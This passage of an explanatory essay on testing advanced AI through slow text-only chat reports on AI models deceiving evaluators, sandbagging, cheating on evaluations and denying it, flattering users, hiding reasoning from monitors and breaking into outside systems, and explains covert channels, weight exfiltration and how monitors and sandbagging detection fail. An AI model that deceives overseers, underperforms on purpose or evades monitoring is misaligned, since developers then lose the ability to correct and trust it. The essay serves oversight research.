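- The model's own data gets out. This could be its weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), the developer's confidential instructions, or a password that happened to be in the training text.
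- Harmful knowledge reaches readers, for example when the model gives an evaluator working instructions for making a weapon.
- Facts about the evaluators and the outside world reach the model.
- Text has effects when people use it later, because they run code from the chat, follow a plan or train another model on the transcripts.

A precaution against one of these may do nothing about another. For example, limiting the channel's speed makes copying out the weights extremely slow but hardly delays sending a recipe.

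### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied part of this problem long before language models existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns, such as one that calculates taxes. The customer wants the answer but doesn't want the program to send the data to its owner. Lampson pointed out that a leak usually leaves no trace, so the customer has no evidence to complain with, as they would if the answer were wrong.

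The program can leak data even if its files and messages are blocked. The owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. A bill that can take any of 1,024 values carries ten bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more. The program can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program on the same machine can read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel because nobody meant it to carry information. It may be slow and noisy, but a suitable code will get a message through however faint the signal is.

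Lampson considered isolating the program from all others but judged this impractical. He proposed instead that the customer decide in advance what each channel will show, for example by fixing the price. Enforcing this might mean slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity to disguise the real pattern. A customer who can accept some leakage can use fewer resources by limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

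The human-speed cap applies this less demanding option to the chat itself. If the developer also releases every reply at the same interval after the question, regardless of difficulty, the timing carries no information. Lampson's rules also forbid a confined program from keeping any memory between uses, which is another reason to start every chat fresh.

However, Lampson's customer already owned the secret and could safely read the program's answer. In a slow chat, the answer itself may be what the developer needs to contain, and the evaluator receives it through normal use of the channel. Lampson's rules therefore help prevent hidden data leaks, but they don't stop the model from giving an evaluator dangerous instructions on request.

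### How much a slow channel can carry

Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI to human speed, aiming for 51 words, or about 68 tokens, every 92 seconds. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits of information. The channel can therefore carry at most 68 × 17.6 ÷ 92, or about 13 bits a second.

To reach that ceiling, the model would have to write random strings of tokens, which the evaluators would notice. A message hidden in readable prose has to carry far fewer bits per token. The last column of the table uses an illustrative rate of one hidden bit per token.

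| What gets out | At the ceiling of 13 bits a second | Hidden in prose at one bit per token |
|---|---|---|
| A 16-byte encryption key | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| A 100-byte password | 1 minute | 18 minutes |
| A one-megabyte document | 7 days | 4 months |
| One terabyte of weights | 20,000 years | 340,000 years |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thousand parallel chats would need about 20 years to carry that much, with the model writing continuously. In a more realistic study, five evaluators chatting for eight hours a day over 20 working days would produce about 800,000 words. Those words could carry at most 2.4 megabytes, or roughly one part in 400,000 of the weights.

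Model weights are unlikely to leak through the chat window, since a model without tools can't open the file that contains them. A thief would go through the computers behind the chat. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists limits on outgoing network traffic among the security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Weights are so large that copying them out uses enough bandwidth for security systems to detect and block the transfer. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who has broken into much of its system would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed.

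No speed limit can protect short secrets and still leave room for a conversation. At the ceiling, an encryption key fits into a single reply, and leaking it could do more damage than leaking megabytes of other data. At one hidden bit per token, the developer would have to end the whole study after about 96 words to keep a 16-byte key from getting out. It is better to make sure the model never has such secrets, by keeping passwords out of its instructions and changing any that its training data might have included.

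A hidden message also needs a recipient. The program in Lampson's example had an owner waiting outside, but a quarantined model may have nobody, unless a staff member is helping it or a later model reads the transcripts. If a person rewords each reply before passing it on, any message that depended on the exact wording is lost, but a message carried by the substance of the reply, such as which of two plans the model recommends, still gets through. The text-only condition rules out two other risks that Babcock and colleagues warned about, which are that a clever system could hide messages in images or use an image to exploit faults in the software that processes it.

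### What evaluators give away

The speed cap applies only to the model's messages. An evaluator can paste in a three-hundred-page document in a second, perhaps without having read all of it. Pasted code often contains its author's username, and a question about this morning's news reveals the date. Some useful facts also require very little information. For example, the model needs only three bits to identify which of eight evaluators is typing, and their spelling habits might provide them.

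Babcock and colleagues expected that AI systems with widely differing goals would want to pass any test they knew about, "even if they're being tested for a property they lack". They also expected such systems to try to take control of the test environment to gain information and leverage. For example, a model that knew which evaluator was a biologist could play down its knowledge of biology only with that person and seem frank with everyone else.

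Evaluators can use invented names and have a colleague check each message for stray details before the model receives it. But their questions still reveal what they are worried about. If an evaluator asks ten times how the model would get past a firewall, the model can infer something about the developer's plans. If the model keeps no memory between chats, it at least has to infer this again each time.

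### Two oracles with narrower channels

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed two question-answering systems, or oracles, that would be safer than one that can write freely. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one message it could send would get it released, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Such an oracle will send such a message unless its designers change what it can gain or what it can say.

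Their "counterfactual oracle" gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. People ask about something they will be able to measure, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers with a number.
3. Usually, the developer shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone for good. It waits three months, compares the answer with the actual price and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

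The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *o* is the oracle's answer and *F* is the true value. *I* is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if people read it. *S* is a "proper scoring rule", a way of scoring forecasts so that the forecaster does best by giving its true expectation. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². Suppose the oracle is forecasting a price that is equally likely to be 10 or 20. An answer of 15 always loses 25 points, while an answer of 10 loses either 0 or 100, an average of 50. The oracle does best by answering 15, its true expectation.

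The oracle gets no reward for manipulating people with its answer, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads that answer.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was published, the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the public read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

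An evaluator would also have to give up most of what makes conversation useful. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if an automatic system can later score the answer, so the evaluator can't ask it to explain itself. Even asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone actually tests the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. When the system hides one oracle's answer, people also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

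The other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", can choose only from a short list of answers. Its operators first make sure that no answer on the list could lead to the oracle's release. They read the answer it picks, act on it, see how things turn out, and then give the reward before asking anything else.

For example, they might list some companies and ask whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward could be (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of companies and *r* is the chosen company's rank. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for picking the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

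The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that each look harmless. Two oracles running at the same time could do this too. If each chooses from 32 approved answers (five bits), together they can produce 1,024 combinations, which the people who approved the answers have not checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking and rewarding the first answer before running the second oracle. A single reply in a slow chat can carry up to 1,200 bits, 240 times as much as one of these answers.

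People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so a prediction can cause the outcome it describes. For example, if the oracle predicts that a share will rise, investors may rush to buy it and push up the price. The oracle is better suited to questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. An evaluator could ask which of 32 lines in a proof contains an error, and a mathematician could check the reply in minutes. But such a short reply wouldn't show evaluators the model's reasons or how the model behaves when it can write freely, including whether it tries to manipulate them.

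The counterfactual design also protects people only if the oracle pursues the reward its designers chose. A misaligned language model may have other goals, and then the reward rule gives it no reason to behave safely. A short list of permitted answers restricts each answer whatever the model's goals are, so it would be the better precaution when nobody knows those goals.

### Harmful knowledge

A dangerous fact can fit into a fifty-word reply, but a single fact is rarely enough to make a weapon. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that AI would increase the risk from biological and similar weapons mostly by helping with long processes over repeated conversations. It therefore did not design its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 to block single facts that are already widely available.

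Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much beginners gained from such help. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous answers. This second group had GPT-5 for about the last two weeks, starting the day OpenAI released it.

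Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit on its main measure. The AI group did better at cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% without AI, though this difference could have been due to chance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

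AI may have made a difference that the trial failed to detect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

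Slow chat would not have restricted these participants much. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, while a four-hour session at human speed allows about 78 exchanges if each side takes 92 seconds per message. The cap would have shortened the answers, and the text-only condition would have blocked the photographs that 60% of the AI group uploaded. Neither heavier use of the models nor more images predicted success in cell culture.

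The risk that a slow chat would turn a novice evaluator into a weapon-maker therefore looks small for the GPT-5 of 2025. The trial is weaker evidence about evaluators with specialist training, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, and almost no evidence about a much stronger model. Slow chat helps here mainly because so few people take part. The precautions against persuasion call for several independent readers, but every extra reader of a dangerous answer is another person who knows it. The developer could let many people read the ordinary transcripts but store the dangerous ones separately and limit them to a few specialists.

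### Text that people use later

Transcripts remain after the study ends, and an engineer who later copies a function from one may not know that an untrusted model wrote it. Clear labels would help, as would an independent review before anyone runs code or adopts a plan from the transcripts.

Reading the transcripts is a weaker safeguard if another model will be trained on them. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything except numbers in the right format, then trained a "student", a copy of the same starting model, on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

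*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the fuller account, includes a more worrying version of the experiment. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure computer code, which also made it give harmful answers on other subjects. They then trained a student only on the teacher's number sequences, after removing 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. When the teacher instead wrote correct solutions to school mathematics problems, the figure was about 8%.

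Cloud and colleagues also proved that the effect is expected when teacher and student start with the same weights. Take the simple case where the student learns by reducing its squared error, and suppose the teacher's training has changed its weights by a small amount *d*. The teacher's output then changes by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. A small step of size ε towards copying this output changes the student's weights by ε*J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of the student's change and the teacher's is ε|*Jd*|², which can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change and nearly always moves at least partly in the same direction, whatever the text is about.

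Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it depends on LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the model's original weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when they changed the standing instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

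Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then found the effect in a small model even when they trained all its weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, although it was usually much weaker. Among the training runs that showed a larger gain than every comparison run, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student began as the same model, and 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order.

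Models can pass on more complicated traits too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Another student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students never matched their teachers, and some traits transferred well only when the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which a chat transcript doesn't contain.

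In one of these experiments, a trait passed from one model to another through ordinary text. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student model trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. Five evaluators would collect about 16,000 replies in a month of slow chat, so although most of those replies would be shorter, slow chat could still produce enough text to pass on a trait. The developer would probably want to train the next version of the same model on the transcripts, and the effect is strongest when teacher and student are the same model. Using only the replies in which the model behaved well would not reliably prevent the trait from passing on.

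*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that identified and blocked this kind of transfer without harming what the student was meant to learn. It worked on datasets made to carry known traits, but a developer with a new model wouldn't know which trait to test for after training. Until such methods have a longer record, the developer can keep the transcripts out of training and have people write new examples based on what the evaluators learned. Reading the transcripts doesn't carry the same risk, even for another AI model. When Cloud and colleagues put the owl-loving model's numbers into another model's prompt instead of training it on them, the second model's preferences didn't change.

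## Whether people can judge what the model tells them

Evaluators have time to read a slow chat and think about it. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert reviewed 190 studies in 2019 and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, about seven times as fast as the model types. At that speed, an evaluator can read a fifty-word reply in about 13 seconds and then has more than a minute to think before the model could finish typing another.

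Extra time to read an answer helps only people who know enough to judge it. If the model writes that a certain painkiller is safe for people with kidney disease, a kidney specialist can tell almost at once whether that is right, but a software engineer would have to ask someone, however long they had to read it. The answer may also be accurate but omit that the painkiller is dangerous in combination with another drug. A specialist who notices the omission can't tell from the text whether the model lacked this information or deliberately withheld it.

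A developer can hire specialists to check the model's answers as long as they have more expertise than the model. Once the model surpasses everyone available, all its evaluators will struggle to tell whether its answers are right.

### Wrong answers that people approve of

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People rate the model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the model towards answers that this program rates highly. The method rewards wrong answers that people mistake for right ones.

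In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave participants between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Some tasks were questions about a long passage, and others asked for short programs. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), participants approved more of its answers, although it had become no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs.

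Nobody had told the model to mislead people. On the reading questions, it had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming tasks, it wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try. For example, a program for finding the middle value of a list might work for three or five numbers but fail for four.

The models in that study were small, and the participants had only minutes, while evaluators would have days. Developers also now do much of their training on problems whose answers a program can check. But they still use people's ratings for matters such as tone, and those ratings contributed to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

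*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI thought afterwards that its changes, taken together, had weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the company ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model and gave the update to a small share of users. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the update. Some experts felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had no launch test that measured flattery. It released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

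This gives some support to slow chat, because experts who talked with the model sensed a problem that the automated tests had missed. But they couldn't name it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user trial, which it later called the wrong decision. Showing the model the same flawed work twice, once as the user's and once as a stranger's, could have measured what made the experts uneasy. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch because of such impressions even when the user trials look good. In a slow-chat study, the developer would need to make that commitment before the first session, since most of what evaluators report would be impressions.

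### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o at least behaved the same for its testers as for everyone else. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that someone is testing it, might behave differently during a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two ways in which such a model could mislead. It could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so that its developers underestimate it. It could also appear more honest and cooperative than it would be in use, particularly if it infers that its release depends on seeming safe.

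Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. A model's score was how often it gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models also did far better than chance when asked what a test was for.

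Models and people both found tests harder to recognise in chat than in transcripts of agents at work, which is a point in favour of chat. However, the researchers asked the models outright whether they were looking at a test, and a model that could answer correctly might never have considered the question unprompted.

By late 2026, leading models often considered, unprompted, whether they were being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of its runs on one such test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

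A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently as a result. Anthropic tried to measure this effect in its audits of Mythos 5.2, as cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

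Cheema complains that nobody can tell from the 43% in which direction, or how far, the awareness changed those choices. This matters a great deal for a release decision. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it recognises as tests and in 5% of those it takes to be real. If it recognises nine tests in ten, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%, of conversations. If customers' conversations all look real to the model, it will misbehave in 5% of them, more than three times the rate evaluators saw. A model that behaved the same way in both cases could recognise every test without distorting the results.

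Even specialists who have the full results can disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested explains its behavior. Anthropic and AISI both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed on why newer models had behaved better. Either better training or this awareness could explain the improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its safety case the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

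### Why a slow chat may give itself away

A slow, formal chat combines features that rarely occur together in ordinary use: the replies have to be very short, the model has no tools, and strangers keep asking about weapons, honesty and what it wants. Suppose the model initially assumes that one conversation in a hundred is a test, and that each of these three features is ten times as common in tests as in real use. If the features are independent, the odds that this is a test rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a few weak clues can together make the model fairly confident that it is being tested.

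A language model cannot detect how long text took to arrive, so the slow pace will not be one of the clues if the developer leaves out time stamps. The length limit is harder to hide, because the developer has to either tell the model about it or cut its answers short. Evaluators can also replace some of their formal questions with conversations from an earlier model's users, but a fifty-word answer to a user who asked for a full report would still look odd.

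Evaluators can disguise tests on some subjects more easily than on others. A request for help with a wedding speech looks the same in a test as in real life. It is much harder to invent a natural reason for a member of the public to ask a model whether it would resist being switched off, yet evaluators most need the model to believe the conversation is real when they ask that kind of question.

### Deliberate underperformance

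Evaluators can catch a clumsy attempt to hide an ability with simple statistics. On a test of 100 questions with four possible answers each, a model that guessed every answer would get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or lower only about once in 7,000 such tests, so a model that scored that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

A more careful model would aim for a believable score, such as its predecessor's 60. It would miss mostly the harder questions and make the mistakes a weaker model makes. Its answers would then not look unusual, and asking a thousand more questions would only confirm that it performs like its predecessor.

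In December 2025 AISI published the results of a test of ten methods of detecting this behaviour. One team trained some models to underperform, and a second team couldn't reliably tell them from ordinary ones. Methods that looked only at what the models wrote failed when the underperformers imitated a weaker model well. Training a suspect model on a correct example of the task was a better way to bring out its full ability, but that requires access to the model's weights, and evaluators using a slow chat would have only the model's writing.

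The evaluators' best protection in chat is that a model must be consistent to hide an ability. If it explains a laboratory technique badly when asked directly, then corrects a subtle mistake in the same technique while editing somebody's essay, it has revealed the ability. But this only works if the model slips, and when each chat starts afresh, it can stay consistent without remembering earlier lies, as long as it makes the same judgement each time about whether to hide the ability.

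### What visible reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators who can read this reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, have more evidence than the reply alone. In the case of the flawed proof, the model might write in its reasoning that the second page has a gap and that the user seems proud of the result, then praise the argument in its reply. Evaluators would learn from one sentence of that reasoning what they might otherwise need several fresh chats to find out.

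OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that looking for misbehaviour in a model's reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at its actions and final answers. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a second AI model watched for agents secretly carrying out side tasks. Letting this monitor also read GPT-5's reasoning raised the share of cases it caught by over 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggests this may be because only summaries of Claude's reasoning were available, or because the monitor usually caught Claude without them. A developer running a slow-chat study should therefore give evaluators the original reasoning rather than a summary, even though it takes far longer to read.

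A model's written reasoning helps people judge its answer only if they can follow it and it includes the steps that mattered. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring these two properties, which it calls legibility and coverage, on hard tasks that a model solves. The paper states that its method doesn't test whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model could write a complete and readable argument that had nothing to do with its decision.

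### Why visible reasoning is weakening

This kind of reading can fail if a model does the work without writing anything down or controls what it writes. Recent models have become better at both.

AISI measures the first ability with mathematics problems that a model has to answer without written working. It grades each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. 凤凰网 reports that earlier models could handle problems of up to about six minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra up to about 40. Nobody knows how well skill at unwritten mathematics carries over to unwritten scheming. Still, a model in a slow chat only has to write short replies, and choosing which facts to leave out of a fifty-word reply seems easier than solving a 40-minute problem.

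The second ability is newer. In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could control their reasoning when asked to, for example by leaving something out, and was pleased to find them surprisingly bad at it. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving things out when told to, though they still struggled to do so throughout reasoning that was tens of thousands of words long. AISI explicitly instructed the models to do this, so it didn't measure how often they do it without being asked.

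OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looked for the causes. Models that had learned to predict text better, as measured by lower perplexity, were better at reasoning without writing, as were models with certain changes to their internal design. Later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models had written, could increase a model's control over its visible reasoning. In the March tests, control had instead fallen as later training increased, so the effect probably depends on what the later training rewards.

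Wang and colleagues called both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how hard a model is to monitor, but concluded that monitoring through visible reasoning will get harder as models become more intelligent. The link with perplexity is awkward for developers because lowering perplexity is one of their main goals. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence of a strong correlation between the two and called on all the leading developers to publish their figures.

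*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that training a model to produce final answers people like could also change its reasoning, even if nobody rated the reasoning itself. The same weights usually produce both, so a habit learned for one can spread to the other. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how people might lose the means of overseeing AI systems. Taylor, speaking only for himself, wrote at the time that people could usually catch models that deliberately did bad things, sometimes because the models admitted it, but that this might become harder.

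Seven months later, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests showed several properties that monitoring relies on getting weaker. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some had weakened faster than expected. OpenAI also acknowledged in its system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning had.

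AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Slow chat mostly involves neither kind, because a model can lie about what it wants in one sentence and may not need to plan the lie. Evaluators should therefore give less weight, with each new generation of models, to reasoning that shows no sign of misbehaviour. They should also avoid telling the model that they read its reasoning, since OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of it once told that a monitor was watching.

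### Answers that a program can check

An evaluator can check some answers without knowing whether the model is honest. For example, if the model answers that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check.

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, extends this to long arguments. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. An evaluator who can't follow the proof can still rely on the result, but they have to check that the theorem is the one they asked for. This can be tricky because a formal statement may not mean what a mathematician would assume. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, and 1 divided by 0 equals 0. But the evaluator may have only a few lines to check, even when the proof is thousands of lines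 long.

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, proposed focusing on oracles of this kind. They thought systems that answer everyday questions in ordinary language were poor candidates for rigorous analysis because their designs varied so much, and that mathematics was more promising. They wanted to connect computer algebra systems, which calculate answers, to theorem provers such as Lean, which establish that a result is true.

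Sarma and Hay's examples show why the calculating half needs a check. A computer algebra system asked for the integral of *x*ⁿ returns *x*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1). When *n* is −1, this formula divides by zero, and the right answer is the natural logarithm of *x*. A person who uses the formula in the middle of a long calculation may never notice. A theorem prover would require proof that *n* is not −1 before accepting it. Sarma and Hay also pointed out that checking a proof often takes much less computation than finding one. But they worried that an oracle could give answers that are hard to verify and use them to carry out a plan its users don't know about.

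Machine checking fits poorly with the rules of slow chat. A 2,000-line proof with ten words a line would take the model nine and a half hours to type. A Lean file can also contain ordinary program instructions, so checking one breaks the rule against running code from the chat. The developer could make an exception by using an isolated computer that reports only whether the proof passed, and could lift the speed cap for proofs that nobody needs to read. Evaluators could then safely learn how good the model was at mathematics, which is some evidence of its power, but this would help them very little in deciding whether to release it.

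### Questions about aims

The proof checker Lean can reject an invalid proof because the rules of logic determine whether each step follows. An evaluator who asks whether the model would resist being switched off has no such rules for checking the answer, and the event hasn't happened yet. A well-meaning model would write that it wouldn't resist, but a misaligned model that wanted to be released would write the same thing, as would a model that had simply learned from its training that this is the expected reply.

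Consistent answers don't solve this, since all three models could give the same answer a hundred times. The internal readings that Anthropic uses might eventually help, but a chat study wouldn't include them, and they still need interpretation because researchers can't yet read a model's aims directly from them.

Evaluators can more easily check what a model says about its past actions. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Those denials were informative only because the researchers already knew what the models had done. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, so evaluators often have a chance to make this kind of check when models do real tasks. In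 a text-only chat, the model only writes, so evaluators have hardly any actions to compare with its account of itself. Giving it tools in a sandbox is riskier, but it creates a record evaluators can use to check whether the model tells the truth about what it did.

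## What happened when labs tested strong models before release

Developers already give new models tools and test them in sandboxes before release, and many of these tests have revealed things that a chat would have missed. In the summer of 2026, developers also disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of companies unconnected to the tests.

### How OpenAI studied GPT-5

More than 400 outside testers and experts worked on GPT-5 before August 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). They mostly tested the slower "thinking" model. Some typed messages to it as a customer would, some sent it questions from their own software, and some gave it a computer to use.

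The test most like a slow chat concerned violent attacks. Twenty-five people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement typed requests and received replies from both GPT-5 and its predecessor, o3, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5 the safer model 65% of the time. Evaluators could repeat this test in a slow chat, but the result might change. Part of the difference between the models came from how much detail each gave, and a fifty-word limit on replies would leave little room for detail from either.

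Microsoft assigned more than 70 of its own experts to test GPT-5 for several weeks and used software to extend the work to almost a million hostile conversations. The model strongly resisted simple, generic attacks, but longer attacks tailored to it sometimes worked. It also sometimes responded poorly to users in mental distress. People could have found both faults by typing, though not at that scale.

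Nineteen biologists with doctorates spent a total of about 380 hours over ten days looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks, or about one for every eight hours of work. At that rate, five evaluators would find nearly a hundred possible jailbreaks in a month, although short, slow replies would reduce the number. OpenAI judged that three of the 46 reports contained information of practical use for a biological weapon, and that its monitoring software would have blocked all three. AISI, which had confidential details of the safeguards, found a jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI was still fixing this when it published the system card.

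Other findings depended on tools. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a Linux computer with hacking software and five simulated networks to attack. Without hints, the thinking model completed none of the five in 30 attempts at each. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested the model on 36 hacking challenges, and it solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 8 of the 14 medium and none of the 4 hard. The company concluded that GPT-5 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Evaluators would have had much less evidence for that conclusion if they had only asked GPT-5 to describe an attack.

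OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 would admit that it couldn't do a task. When the browsing tool was broken, GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. When OpenAI asked about an image but left the image out, GPT-5 did so 9% of the time and o3 did so 87% of the time. An evaluator in a slow chat could run a version of the second test by asking about a missing attachment, and would probably have caught o3 within minutes. But the first test is impossible in a slow chat, because the model has no tools.

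Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran more than 4,600 trials and found that GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of them, half the rate for o3. Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. In a test involving aircraft records, GPT-5 acted covertly 3.4% of the time when its goal was to keep the aircraft in service, and 20.7% of the time when the instructions called a goal its only measure of success. In its reasoning, GPT-5 often wrote about what the grader wanted, so Apollo found it hard to tell whether the model was behaving honestly or trying to pass the test.

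OpenAI also tried the quick model on some real ChatGPT traffic before release. Compared with GPT-4o, flattery was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI's study therefore went far beyond typed chats with experts, and included software that sent questions in bulk, agentic tests such as METR's, and use by real customers.

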